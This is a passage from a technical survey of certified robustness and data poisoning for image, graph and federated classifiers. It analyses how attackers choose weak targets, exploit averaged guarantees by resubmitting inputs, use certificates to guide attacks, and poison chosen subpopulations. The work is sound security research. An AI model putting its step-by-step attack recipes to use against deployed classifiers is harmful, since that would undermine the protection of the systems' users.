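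The calculation assumes that the candidates are independent. Ten frames from the same second of video are nearly one candidate, so at 70% certified accuracy the chance that at least one is exposed stays near 30%. If each candidate is typical of the test set but they are related in an unknown way, the chance is at most n times the exposed share. For ten candidates, that limit is 1% at 99.9% certified accuracy, but at 70% it exceeds 100% and is useless. An attacker who knows where the weak inputs are can do better than the table, because they can choose candidates that aren't typical of the test set.

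For a fixed list of possible targets, such as the enrolled photographs in an access system, the defender can report the smallest certified radius on the list instead of an average. That radius holds for whichever entry the attacker picks, but it is likely to be zero, since one uncertified photograph makes it zero. The average certified radius, by contrast, can be high even when many entries have a radius of zero, because a few very large radii raise it.

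### Exposed or breakable

An exposed target is one without a proof of robustness, and an attack on it may still fail. Suppose the best known attack leaves the classifier correct on 80% of random inputs, while certified accuracy is 70%. The true robust share lies between these figures, so the probability that a random input is breakable or already misclassified is between 20% and 30%. If the attacker can choose from ten random inputs, the probability that at least one is breakable or already misclassified is between 89% and 97%. Even if no better attack exists, choosing from ten inputs therefore raises the probability from 20% to 89%.

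An attacker can benefit from choosing the target without computing any certificates. Anyone with a copy of the model can privately run an ordinary attack on each candidate and use one where the attack succeeds.

### A system that abstains

If a system abstains when the certificate fails, an attacker who stays within the perturbation budget cannot make it give a different answer by choosing a poorly certified target. But the attacker can still choose targets where it is easier to force an abstention, or inputs that the model gets wrong even when unaltered.

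*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) shows how common those errors are. Ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5 certified 70% of the paper's ImageNet photographs at radius 0.14, but only 56% were both certified and correctly classified. The remaining 14% of photographs were certified with the wrong class. An attacker with ten independent photographs has a 78% chance of holding at least one of these, and the system will accept it without any changes to it.

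### Searching for false certificates

Cohen and colleagues allow each smoothing run a failure probability of 0.001, so certifying 10,000 inputs can produce up to ten false certificates on average. A user who picks an input at random has at most a 0.1% chance of relying on a false certificate. An attacker needs only one false certificate to exist, and if every run failed independently with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one would be 99.995%.

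To find an input whose certified radius is too large, an attacker would have to see the certified radii and rerun the vote with many more noisy copies. The attacker would also usually gain little. If the base classifier returns the leading class with probability 0.9999 on an input, the true radius is 3.72σ. A vote over 100,000 copies is unanimous about once in 22,000 runs, and the certified radius is then 3.81σ. Larger overstatements are much rarer.

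A union bound solves this problem for a fixed list of inputs. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so if each of 10,000 certificates has a failure probability of at most one in ten million, the chance of any false certificate on the list is at most 0.001. The stricter limit reduces the certified radius only slightly. The largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify, which requires a unanimous vote, falls from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. For a vote of 90,300 out of 100,000 with σ = 0.5, the radius falls from 0.641 to 0.635.

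The union bound doesn't require independent failures, so it holds even if the certifier reuses the same noise for the whole list. Cao and colleagues' random-group certificates rely on this.

### Attempts without limit

A defender can divide the failure probability among certificates only if they know how many there will be, and a public service doesn't. An attacker can submit new inputs or repeat the same one, and each run draws fresh noise that could produce a false certificate. If each run can fail with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one failure can reach 50% after 693 runs. With a probability of one in ten million, it takes about 6.9 million runs.

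Smoothing is slow, which gives it some protection in practice. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. At that speed, 693 runs take 21 hours on one processor, and 6.9 million take 24 years. Resubmitting an input also extends the attacker's reach very little. Suppose a system accepts inputs with a certified radius of 0.5, using σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies. An altered input with a true radius of 0.497 should fail the check, and it passes by luck only about once in 90,000 attempts.

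A defender who wants a guarantee for any number of submissions can allow each one a smaller failure probability than the last. If submission t gets 0.001/(t(t + 1)), the probabilities add up to at most 0.001, however many submissions arrive. By the millionth submission, the largest certifiable radius has dropped to 3.39σ, which is still useful.

This schedule requires fresh noise for every submission, drawn after the input has arrived. If the noise is reused, an attacker can learn about it from earlier answers and search for an input on which those samples give a misleading vote. The failure probability then can't be divided over a list of inputs, because no list was fixed before the noise was drawn. This problem affects two of the federated certificates. In CRFL, Xie and colleagues reuse one set of noisy models for every test input. The random-group version of FLCert also keeps the same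 sampled models, and its theorem covers only a given test set. Disjoint groups avoid the problem because the server counts all the votes exactly and doesn't need to estimate anything.

### Certificates that are right on average

The proxy certificate of Zargarbashi and colleagues is faster than the full smoothing certificate but gives up the guarantee for each input. Its proxy is a simple test that approves an input if the base classifier gives the predicted class a high enough score on a single noisy copy. The method limits how often the proxy approves an input whose class an attacker has changed. This limit is marginal, meaning it holds on average over inputs drawn at random.

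The defender sets the proxy's threshold once, before deployment:

1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled inputs of the kind the system will receive.
2. Run the full smoothing certificate on each one at the chosen radius, and note which ones it refuses.
3. Add noise to each input once and record the classifier's score for the predicted class.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy would approve few enough of the refused inputs.

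The number of wrong approvals the defender can allow in calibration depends on the tolerated error rate and the radius. Suppose the defender will tolerate 5%, with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14. The proxy's approval is a yes-or-no function of a noisy input, so the smoothing bound applies to it as it does to a class. A perturbation of size 0.14 can raise an approval probability of 2.7% to at most 5%, so the defender calibrates to 2.7% on unaltered inputs. With 500 calibration inputs and a small correction for the sample size, the defender must set the threshold so that the proxy approves at most 12 inputs that the full certificate refused.

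The 2.7% is an average, and some inputs have a higher approval probability than others. The argument still holds because the smoothing bound is concave, so for a given average before the attack, the average after it is highest when every input has the same probability.

When an input arrives, the system finds its class from a vote of 50 noisy copies and then uses one more copy for the approval. If the proxy refuses, the system can abstain or fall back on the full certificate. Zargarbashi and colleagues report these results for ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, at radius 0.14 and a tolerance of 5%:

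| Method | Photographs approved | Approved by the proxy but refused by smoothing | Network runs per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing certificate | 70.1% | none | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 2.3% | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing if it refuses | 72.4% | 2.3% | 829 |

The proxy alone is 39 times faster than smoothing. The fallback version, which runs the full certificate on photographs the proxy refuses, is only 2.4 times faster. It never rechecks the proxy's approvals, and it approves more photographs than smoothing only because it keeps the unsupported ones. Some of the 2.3% may still be robust, since smoothing refuses many inputs that no attack can break.

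The proxy was correct on 48.5% of photographs that it also approved, compared with 41% certified accuracy for LipNeXt at the same radius. The two figures measure different things. An attacker who picks the photograph can search for the proxy's mistakes but cannot falsify a LipNeXt certificate.

Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is "not conditional on any particular input, class, or subpopulation". They assume that the attacker knows the model and the unaltered input and can choose any perturbation within the radius, but does not control which unaltered inputs arrive. An attacker who selects a target violates this assumption. If false approvals occurred at the full 5%, the chance of at least one would be 40% among ten independent candidates and 99% among a hundred.

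The tests support the guarantee within its assumptions. On CIFAR-10 images that a standard attack had altered by up to 0.12, the proxy wrongly approved 0.7%, far below the permitted 5%, but those images were not chosen for their weakness. On unaltered images at the same radius, the full certificate did not support 12% of approvals for cats and deer, compared with 6% over all classes. Unsupported approvals were also concentrated just above the threshold, so an attacker with a copy of the model would know which scores to look for.

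They suggest a separate threshold for each class as a remedy, but this would need far more calibration data. At radius 0.25, the proxy cannot approve any input until it has at least 62 calibration inputs, so 1,000 ImageNet classes would need at least 62,000. The method would also need a rule for which threshold applies after an attack has changed the predicted class. Even then, the attacker could choose the weakest image within a class.

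The guarantee also averages over calibration sets and noise. Across 500 random calibration sets of 500 CIFAR-10 images, the rate of unsupported approvals at radius 0.12 averaged 2.8%, under the calibration limit of 3.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Many individual thresholds must therefore have had rates above the limit, and an attacker faces only the one the defender deployed.

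Averaging over noise lets an attacker resubmit an altered input until it gets through, which is a much greater danger here than for ordinary smoothing. If the proxy accepts the input on 5% of noise draws, the attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 45 attempts, with 51 network runs per attempt. The proof bounds the error only for individual submissions, so a service would have to limit repeated or nearly identical submissions, or tighten the tolerance to allow for them.

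The proxy is still useful. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend it where a known rate of errors is tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or monitoring robustness, and in those settings there may be no attacker choosing the inputs. Park and colleagues' single-pass method has the same limit, because its guarantee is also an average over random inputs.

### Choosing which clients to corrupt

In federated learning, the attacker may choose which clients to corrupt as well as which test inputs to target. A certificate that holds for every set of k malicious clients covers an attacker who picks the worst k, but it may not cover one who watches training and chooses clients as it proceeds.

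In FLCert's theorem for disjoint groups, Cao and colleagues compare a clean set of clients with any set in which at most m have become malicious. The theorem is not stated for clients chosen during training, but the proof extends to them, because m clients can corrupt at most m separately trained models no matter when the attacker chooses them. Every client the attacker ever controls counts towards m, even if the attacker later releases it. An attacker who controls ten clients at a time and switches to ten new ones each round therefore counts as 100 towards m after ten rounds.

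The random-group version is more fragile because some clients belong to more of the sampled groups than others by chance. If the server instead trained a model for every possible group, every client would belong to the same number of groups, and it wouldn't matter which ones the attacker corrupted. With 1,000 clients and 500 random groups of ten, each client belongs to five groups on average, but the 20 clients in the most groups belong to ten or more each. An attacker who knows the sample and corrupts those 20 reaches about a third of the models, whereas 20 clients chosen without knowledge of the sample reach about 18%. The confidence interval is valid only if the sampled groups are typical of all groups, and they no longer are once the attacker has used them to choose clients. The server should therefore keep the groups secret or draw them after the attacker has committed to its clients.

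The privacy-based certificate in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* covers any two sets of users that differ by fewer than K users, whatever strategy the malicious ones follow. This theorem also compares fixed sets, so extending it to users chosen during training would need a separate proof. Such an extension looks plausible, because the server clips every update and adds fresh noise in every round, which limits each user's influence whatever has happened before. However, the privacy guarantee is also stronger because users are sampled at random in each round. An attacker who sees the sample before deciding whom to corrupt can make sure that its users always take part, which removes this benefit.

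That certificate concerns an average over training runs, but the server deploys a single model. So an attacker who has seen the deployed model can pick a test input on which that model differs from the average.

CRFL's bound depends on which clients attack, because it contains their weights. Suppose one of the 20 clients in the MNIST example has a weight of 0.2 and the other 19 share the rest equally. The certified trigger size is then about 1.53 if one of the 19 attacks and 0.32 if the client with the largest weight does. Because the attacker can choose the client, the server has to assume the largest weight and certify only 0.32.

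The timing of the attack matters too. CRFL's theorem covers an attack in only one round, and its bound uses the noise and clipping limit of that round. The server does not know in advance which round that will be. If the server raises the clipping limit from 3 to 6 during training, the constant L rises from 4.12 to 7.07, and the certified trigger size for a late attack, with equal weights, falls from 1.29 to 0.75. If the server calculates the bound for the worst round, the bound also covers an attacker who waits for that round. Nothing before the attack prevents that attacker from choosing its clients late.

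### Which choices each certificate covers

The table lists the choices an attacker can make without invalidating each guarantee. "Class" includes both the target's class and the wrong class the attacker wants. An asterisk marks an entry inferred from the proof but not stated in the theorem.

| Guarantee | Perturbation | Test input | Class | Clients | Moment of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz certificate | Any within the radius | Any certified input | Any | Not applicable | Any time after training* |
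| Smoothing certificate | Any within the radius | Any certified input, apart from sampling error | Any | Not applicable | After training, before the certifier draws the noise* |
| Certified accuracy | Any within the radius | Random inputs only | Not covered* | Not applicable | Any time after training* |
| Proxy certificate | Any within the radius | Random inputs only | Not covered | Not applicable | Before the system draws the noise |
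| CRFL | Triggers up to the certified size | Any certified input, if chosen before the server draws the voting noise* | Not covered with the published constant L, which leaves out label changes* | Any R clients, if the server assumes the heaviest weights* | One round, if the server assumes the worst one* |
| FLCert, disjoint groups | Anything clients send | Any certified input | Any | Any m clients, even if chosen during training* | Any round |
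| FLCert, sampled groups | Anything clients send | Inputs on a list fixed in advance | Any | Any m clients, if chosen without knowing the groups* | Any round |
| User-level privacy | Anything users send | Any certified input, for the averaged prediction | Any | Any set of fewer than K users; choice during training unproved* | Any round |

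## How uneven is vulnerability, and can attackers find the weak targets?

Some targets are much easier to attack than others, and an attacker who has the training data or a copy of the model can often identify them in advance. The most detailed measurements come from data poisoning of ordinary models, which have no certificates. There is less evidence on certified models. Randomised smoothing protects some classes and social groups less than others, and attackers can use certificates to find smaller adversarial perturbations.

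### Nine hundred attacks on pictures of planes

A targeted poisoning attack tries to change the prediction for one chosen test input by altering the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how much the attack's success depends on the target. They ran 900 attacks, trying to make a network assign each of the first 100 plane images in the CIFAR-10 test set to each of the nine wrong classes. The attacker knew the training data and the network's design, and replaced 1% of the training images with imperceptibly altered versions that kept their correct labels. Each attack had eight trials with different random starting weights.

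The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in all eight trials, while 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of them. Luck cannot explain this spread. If every attack had the same 79% chance in each trial, only about 15% would succeed in all eight, and about 1% would succeed in fewer than 40%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should test poisoning attacks on the images that are hardest to attack, because an average over random images makes an attack look more powerful than it is. That is sensible for comparing attacks, but a defender whose attacker can choose the target needs to know the success rate on the easiest images, which here is close to 100%.

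### Predicting which images are easy to poison

Training on clean data gives some indication of which test images are vulnerable to poisoning. Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean CIFAR-10 data for 40 epochs each. For each test image, they measured the share of correct classifications across all networks and epochs, which they call its ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). An image whose predicted class keeps changing during training probably lies near a decision boundary, where a few poisoned examples can push it across.

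The table compares success rates on the images with the highest and lowest EPA. Gradient matching is the attack used in the plane experiment, and feature collision and bullseye polytope are two other attacks. In the transfer-learning tests, the defender trained only the last layer of an existing network.

| Test | Highest EPA | Lowest EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Planes, gradient matching | 47% | 94% |
| Dogs, gradient matching, 0.1% of the data poisoned | 26% | 66% |
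| Transfer learning, feature collision | 1% | 28% |
| Transfer learning, bullseye polytope | 50% | 95% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, gradient matching, one pair of classes | 66% | 25% |

Part of the gap in the first row may come from images that the network gets wrong even without an attack. Clean networks almost never recognised one picture of a car, which had an EPA of 0.03, and attacks on it succeeded 99% of the time. The transfer-learning tests avoid this problem by using only images that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. Those tests still show a gap of 45 percentage points for bullseye polytope and 27 for feature collision.

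EPA separates the extremes better than it ranks ordinary images. On 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. For bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. EPA failed on Tiny-ImageNet, where the supposedly hard images were easier to poison than the supposedly easy ones in three of four tests. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since that dataset has only 500 training images per class.

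Where EPA works, choosing the target can matter more than the amount of poison. Poisoning 0.1% of the data succeeded 70% of the time on the ten CIFAR-10 images with the lowest EPA. On the ten with the highest EPA, the attacker needed to poison 5% of the data, about fifty times as much, for a similar success rate of 72.5%.

Calculating EPA requires knowing the image's true class. A variant, the dominant prediction score, uses the share of predictions that went to the most frequent class, whether or not that class is correct. Neither measure accounts for which wrong class the attacker wants, although this matters too. Attacks on birds succeeded 60% of the time for the hardest wrong class and 84% for the easiest.

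Two finer measures account for that choice. For the first, the poisoning distance, Xu and colleagues start with a clean network and find the direction of weight change that would most quickly make it return the wrong class for the image. The distance is the smallest step in that direction that succeeds. The second measure is a lower limit on the share of poisoned data needed to make training settle on the altered network. It does not certify the image, because an attacker may reach a different network that makes the same mistake with less poisoned data. When Xu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest wrong class for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, each measure ordered eight of the ten pairs correctly.

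A simpler measure, the finished network's confidence in the true class, did not identify the weak targets. In one test, poisoning succeeded 91% of the time against images with an average confidence of 99.99%, compared with 47% against those averaging 99.85%.

Xu and colleagues recommend these measures to defenders because a successful targeted attack barely changes overall accuracy, so monitoring accuracy will not reveal it. Defenders can instead rank their important inputs by vulnerability before any attack and give the most vulnerable ones extra protection, such as manual inspection, a comparison of several models' answers, or a certified defence.

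### Why some groups are easier to poison

An attacker may want to damage predictions for a whole group of similar inputs. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, assume an attacker who has never seen the training data or the trained model but has other data of the same kind. The attacker works in three steps:

1. Train a network on this other data.
2. Sort the inputs into clusters, using the values in the network's last layer to judge which inputs are similar.
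3. Pick a cluster, copy some of its members, give them a wrong label and slip them into the victim's training data.

On CIFAR-10 with 100 clusters, the attack lowered accuracy in the five worst-affected clusters by an average of 62 percentage points. It needed about 180 poisoned images per cluster, compared with 25,000 clean ones, and accuracy outside the target cluster fell by only 1.3 points. Jagielski and colleagues ranked the clusters by damage after attacking them, so the result does not prove that an attacker could have identified the worst five in advance. But an attacker with similar data and enough computing power can test the attack on their own network first. When the attacker built the clusters with a different type of network from the victim's, the damage fell to about 16 points.

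Jagielski and colleagues also tested whether existing attacks work better on targets from one cluster. They used gradient matching to attack 30 CIFAR-10 images at once with 500 poisoned images. The attack changed the model's predictions for an average of 13.4% of the targets when they came from one cluster, compared with 7.2% when they were random images of one class. Both rates are far below the 79% for single planes, because the same poison has to work on 30 targets. A second attack used a single poisoned image against sets of 30 dog photographs. In the five most successful of ten attempts, it changed the predictions for 60% of clustered targets and 24% of random ones.

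Existing defences helped some groups more than others. TRIM, which discards training points that the model fits badly, removed all the damage in one cluster of face photographs, where accuracy had fallen by 48 points without it. In another cluster, accuracy fell by 26 points with TRIM and 24 without it. Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit for algorithms that use only a group's own data to decide the result for that group. If n training points are divided among k groups, an attacker can pick a group for which n/k poisoned points are enough to change the result more than half the time.

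Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, investigated why some groups are easier to attack than others. They counted how many poisoned points it took to make a linear classifier get at least half of a group wrong. On artificial data whose two classes overlapped, almost every group was easy to attack. In one such dataset, the hardest group they show needed poison equal to 3.5% of the clean data. When the classes were well separated, the groups varied much more. In one dataset, the poison needed ranged from just over 5% to almost 36% of the clean data.

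The best predictor of how hard a group was to attack was how much the error on the rest of the data would rise if the classifier got the group wrong. The group's size and the clean classifier's accuracy on it did not predict the difficulty. To measure the rise in error, Rose and colleagues looked for a classifier that fits the clean data as well as possible while getting at least half of the group wrong, and compared its error on the clean data with the original classifier's. If the two errors are close, an attacker can cause mistakes on the group with little effect on other data. If the group sits among many points of its own class, moving the boundary across it also misclassifies its neighbours, and the attacker needs more poison to outweigh them.

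The same pattern held for 2,736 groups in US census data, where the classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Two groups of women in clerical jobs were similar in size, and the clean classifier made no mistakes on either. But the attack needed poison equal to 2% of the training data (about 310 records) for the women recorded as "unmarried" and 7% (about 1,100) for those recorded as "not in family". An attacker could not guess this difference from the group descriptions but could calculate it from the data.

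Xu and colleagues also found that a finished model's performance on a target is a poor guide to how vulnerable that target is. In both studies, the better measures estimate how much the model would have to change to get the target wrong. Defenders who look only for low accuracy or low confidence will therefore miss some weak targets.

These experiments all vary the target and use ordinary training, so they do not measure how much an attacker gains by choosing which clients to corrupt in federated learning. CRFL's bound is weakest for the client with the largest weight, but this follows from the formula rather than from a measured attack.

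### Cats, cars and smoothing

Vulnerability is uneven in certified models too, since their certified radii vary widely between images. The weak images are concentrated in certain classes, so an attacker who knows only an image's class can choose targets better than at random.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, first measured this unevenness for adversarial training, which does not produce certificates. Their attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels.

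| CIFAR-10 class | Error after ordinary training | Error after adversarial training | Error under attack after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11% | 35% | 83% |
| Dog | 10% | 27% | 66% |
| Ship | 4% | 6% | 41% |
| Car | 2% | 6% | 34% |

After ordinary training, the attack succeeded on every image in all four classes. Adversarial training helped cars and ships most, and it caused the most new mistakes on unaltered images of cats and dogs. All the classes have the same number of training images, so a shortage of cat images is not the cause.

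Han Xu's group explain the effect with two overlapping classes, one more spread out than the other. For a linear classifier, training against perturbations is equivalent to moving the two classes closer together. The classifier then minimises total error by giving more of the space between them to the compact class, which adds errors in the spread-out class, which was already harder to classify.

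The same pattern appeared in tests of randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10, at l2 radii of up to about 0.5. Both ordinary and certified errors were high for cats and dogs and low for cars and ships. This is direct evidence that a certified model can have predictable weak spots.

Smoothing can even create a large gap between classes, as *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* shows in theory, and training with noise does not necessarily prevent it. For example, suppose a one-dimensional base classifier returns class B between −1 and 1 and class A everywhere else. With σ = 1, the smoothed classifier returns B only between about −0.93 and 0.93. With σ = 1.5, it returns A everywhere, because even at the centre of B's interval only 49.5% of the noisy copies fall inside it.

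Training can reduce the gap by improving the worst class, which limits what an attacker gains by choosing the class. Han Xu's group gave weak classes more weight and larger perturbations during adversarial training. This lowered the worst class's error under attack from 83% to 70%, while the average error on unaltered images rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. For smoothing, *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) derives a bound on the worst class's error that depends on the smoothed classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it mistakes each class for each other class. The training method penalises that matrix's largest eigenvalue.

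### Differences between social groups

When the inputs describe people, uneven protection is also a question of fairness. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, use the term "robustness bias" for cases where the members of one group lie significantly closer to a decision boundary, or further from it, than everyone else. Without this bias, an attacker with a fixed budget would have no reason to prefer one group over another.

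They used the size of a successful attack as an upper limit on each distance and a smoothing certificate as a lower limit. They calculated certified accuracy within each group, so a group can score low because its certified radii are small or because the model misclassifies more of its inputs even without an attack.

Their main example is UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled by age, gender and race. They trained networks on it to predict a person's age group, which they acknowledge is an ethically doubtful task. Across all the network designs they tested, certified robustness tended to be lower for people labelled Black and people aged 40 to 60, and higher for people labelled Asian and children under 15. Attacks on the unsmoothed networks showed largely similar differences between groups. For some other age groups, the result depended on the network, so an audit of one model may not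 carry over to another.

Estimates from attacks and from smoothing do not always agree. Nanda and colleagues also trained simple linear models, for which they could calculate the exact distances, and checked whether each method correctly identified a group as more or less robust than the rest. Attacks were right in 125 of 151 cases and smoothing in 101, while guessing would be right in about half. Some disagreement is expected because smoothing changes the classifier, so the certificates are better evidence about the smoothed model than about the original.

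Poisoning can also harm social groups unequally. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments on census data, accuracy for Black women with a high-school education fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. On UTKFace, where the task was to predict gender, accuracy for one age group of people labelled Latino or Middle Eastern fell from 100% to 60%, while accuracy for white people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15 points. The 40-point drop was the same at all three attack sizes, which suggests that the test set contained only a few people from that group.

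### Attacks guided by certificates

A certificate excludes a region where an attacker would search in vain. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen and colleagues use this to speed up the search for a small adversarial perturbation:

1. Compute the certificate at the starting image. No perturbation within its radius can change the class, so step slightly further than the radius, in the direction that most reduces the leading class's advantage in the vote.
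2. Repeat from the new image, stepping outside every region already certified for the original class, until the class changes.
3. Compute the certificate of the altered image. Every image within that radius also gets the wrong class, so move back towards the original by almost the full radius.
4. Repeat the third step to make the perturbation smaller.

The attack succeeded on 91% of images against a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.5. In 87% of cases, it found the smallest perturbation of the five attacks tested. Its median perturbation size was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the next best, a standard gradient attack.

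On ImageNet at the same σ, the gap looks larger, with a median of 1.14 for the new attack and 2.05 for the gradient attack. These medians cover only successful attacks, and the new attack succeeded on 63% of photographs, compared with 82% for the gradient attack. The new attack's median may therefore be lower partly because it failed on more of the difficult photographs. Adjusting for each photograph's certified radius reduces the new attack's advantage but doesn't eliminate it. The new attack was also about eleven times faster.

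None of this invalidates a certificate, since every successful perturbation was larger than the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues also start from a given image rather than choosing which image to attack. An attacker who can see the certificates of many possible targets could sort them by radius and start with the smallest.

*Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (2023) applies a similar idea to graph neural networks, which can classify the nodes of a network, such as accounts on a social platform. The attacker can add or remove a limited number of links and tries to cause as many misclassifications as possible. A node's certified size is the number of changed links that its prediction provably withstands. The method modifies an existing attack to target nodes with small certified sizes more heavily, and it works for attacks on a trained model and on the training data.

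Suppose the attacker can change ten links and each change affects only one node. Changing the prediction for a node certified against nine changes would take all ten, whereas the same ten might be enough to change the predictions for five nodes that are each certified against one. A small certified size suggests that a node is vulnerable but doesn't prove it, because the proof may just be weak. The attacker can still use it to choose targets if some wrong guesses are acceptable.

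### Should certificates stay private?

Cullen and colleagues conclude that operators should treat certificates as highly confidential. Hiding only the radius would not be enough, because anyone who sees the vote shares and knows σ can calculate it. Their attack still outperformed the others when it used only an estimate of σ, so a service would have to return only the predicted class.

Keeping certificates secret helps only if the attacker has no copy of the model. Anyone with the weights of a Lipschitz network can compute its certificates, and anyone who can run a smoothed classifier's base network can repeat the vote from which its certificates are calculated. Cullen and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could train a substitute model, but expect that having to do so would make the attack much harder and more expensive.

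Keeping the radii secret also conflicts with abstention. If a system refuses to answer whenever the radius is below a threshold, an attacker can submit a hundred candidates, note which ones it refuses, and get a rough list of weak targets without seeing any radii. The refusals still protect users from wrong answers within the budget, so removing them to keep the list secret would usually do more harm than good.

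Publishing radii lets users decide how far to rely on an answer and lets outsiders check the operator's claims. The guarantee inside the radius doesn't depend on secrecy. For an online service with anonymous users, a reasonable compromise is to keep individual radii and vote shares private but publish certified accuracy for each class and relevant social group. Attackers could use those figures to find weak groups, but they can often measure that themselves with labelled examples, and without the figures customers would see only an average.

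Measures of poisoning difficulty raise the same problem. With a trained network, calculating the poisoning distance for all nine wrong classes of one CIFAR-10 image takes 1.3 seconds, whereas a single gradient-matching experiment can take up to 100 minutes. An attacker with a copy of the model can screen thousands of possible targets in the time one such experiment can take. William Xu's group consider the added risk limited because attackers could always find easy targets by trying many attacks, but that takes much more computation.

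## How much does a poisoner gain from knowing the target in advance?

The poisoning experiments above tested particular attacks on particular networks. Results from learning theory describe how well the best training method could do against the best attack. Suppose an attacker replaces a fraction η of the training data. If the attacker doesn't know which input the model will be tested on, a suitable training method with enough data can keep the error to about 2η. If the attacker does know, the unavoidable error can be on the order of η times the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is.

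### One poisoned data set, or one for each target

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, give the formal definitions. Let S be a clean training set of n examples, S′ any set that differs from it in at most ηn examples, and L(S′) the model that the training method L produces from S′. For a random test input x with true class y, the two kinds of attacker can cause these errors:

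untargeted: the maximum over S′ of P( L(S′)(x) ≠ y )

targeted: P( L(S′)(x) ≠ y for at least one S′ )

An untargeted attacker must choose one poisoned training set before seeing the test input x, whereas a targeted attacker sees x and its label y first and can choose a different set for each input. The targeted error is therefore the share of inputs that an attacker could cause a model to misclassify by targeting them individually, even if no single poisoned model misclassifies them all.

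Gao and colleagues also define weaker attackers, who can only flip labels, add examples or remove them. They call a learner "certifying" if it attaches a certificate, measured in training examples, to each prediction.

The limit of 2η for untargeted attacks is simple to derive in the realisable case, where some rule in the class labels all clean data correctly. The learner chooses the rule with the fewest errors on S′. The true rule makes at most ηn errors there, so the chosen rule also makes at most ηn. Since S and S′ differ in at most ηn examples, the chosen rule makes at most 2ηn errors on the clean set S. With enough data, its error on new inputs is therefore at most slightly above 2η. A more flexible class needs more data, but the limit stays the same.

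### Twenty rare inputs

The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number d of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane into two classes have a VC dimension of 3, because they can split three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) uses such a set of inputs to show why knowing the target helps. With d = 21, for example, one common input might make up 90% of the data and 20 rare inputs 0.5% each. A training set of 10,000 examples would then contain about 50 copies of each rare input, and an attacker with η = 1% could replace 100 examples. Because the class can label the 21 inputs in every possible way, the training method can learn a rare input's label only from the 50 or so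 copies of that input.

An untargeted attacker has to relabel about 25 copies of a rare input to cancel out the true label, so a budget of 100 is enough for four rare inputs, which make up 2% of test draws. A targeted attacker can use the whole budget on the target, which is enough to relabel all 50 copies of any of the 20 rare inputs. A method that predicts from the copies' labels then gets every rare input wrong, for an error of 10%. A method that ignores the copies has to guess. Averaged over the possible labellings, it is wrong on half the rare inputs, for an error of 5%, and no method can guarantee a lower error.

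With 100 rare inputs of the same frequency, the untargeted error stays near 2%, but the targeted error is at least 25%.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that for any class with at least three rules, some data distribution forces a targeted error of at least ηd/32, or 1% if that is smaller. They also describe a training method that never exceeds 42ηd in the realisable case. It is a form of the partition-and-vote scheme that FLCert applies to clients:

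1. Split the data into about 7ηn groups of 1/(7η) examples and train one model on each. The attacker can reach at most a sixth of the groups.
2. Use a known algorithm whose error after k examples is at most d/(k + 1). Each clean model is then wrong with probability at most 7ηd.
3. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a sixth or more of the clean models are wrong about the same input is at most six times that, or 42ηd. Otherwise fewer than a third of the votes are wrong, even after the attack.

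Both bounds on the error are proportional to ηd, but their constants differ by a factor of more than 1,300. For d = 10, the upper bound is below 100% only if the attacker controls less than 0.24% of the data. The theorem therefore shows how the error grows with η and d, but it is little help in predicting the error of a particular system.

### The price of precision

Gao and colleagues have a result that seems to contradict this upper bound. Half of their inputs lie on a circle above the origin and are in the positive class, and the other half lie on a matching circle below it and are in the negative class. The rules are planes through the origin. To attack one input, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A plane tilted steeply enough to cut off both arcs fits the altered labels perfectly.

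With a budget of 1%, the two arcs hold about 0.67% of the data, and a model that learns the tilted plane is wrong only there. But the attacker can centre an arc on any input. Any training method whose error on clean data shrinks to zero as the data grow would also learn the tilted plane, because the altered data are exactly what clean data would be if that plane were the true one. The targeted error therefore approaches 100% for every such method.

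These planes have a VC dimension of 3, so for η = 0.1% the method of Hanneke and colleagues keeps the targeted error below 13%. The two theorems don't conflict, because this method never becomes perfectly accurate. It trains each model on a group of about 143 examples, however large the data set, so a model's training data rarely includes a flipped label. This protects against poisoning but gives up accuracy that clean data would have allowed.

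Experiments by Gao and colleagues are consistent with this. The researchers attacked nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two types of neural network, and found that the methods with higher ordinary accuracy could be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. Two common ways of preventing overfitting, dropout and a penalty on large weights, did not help.

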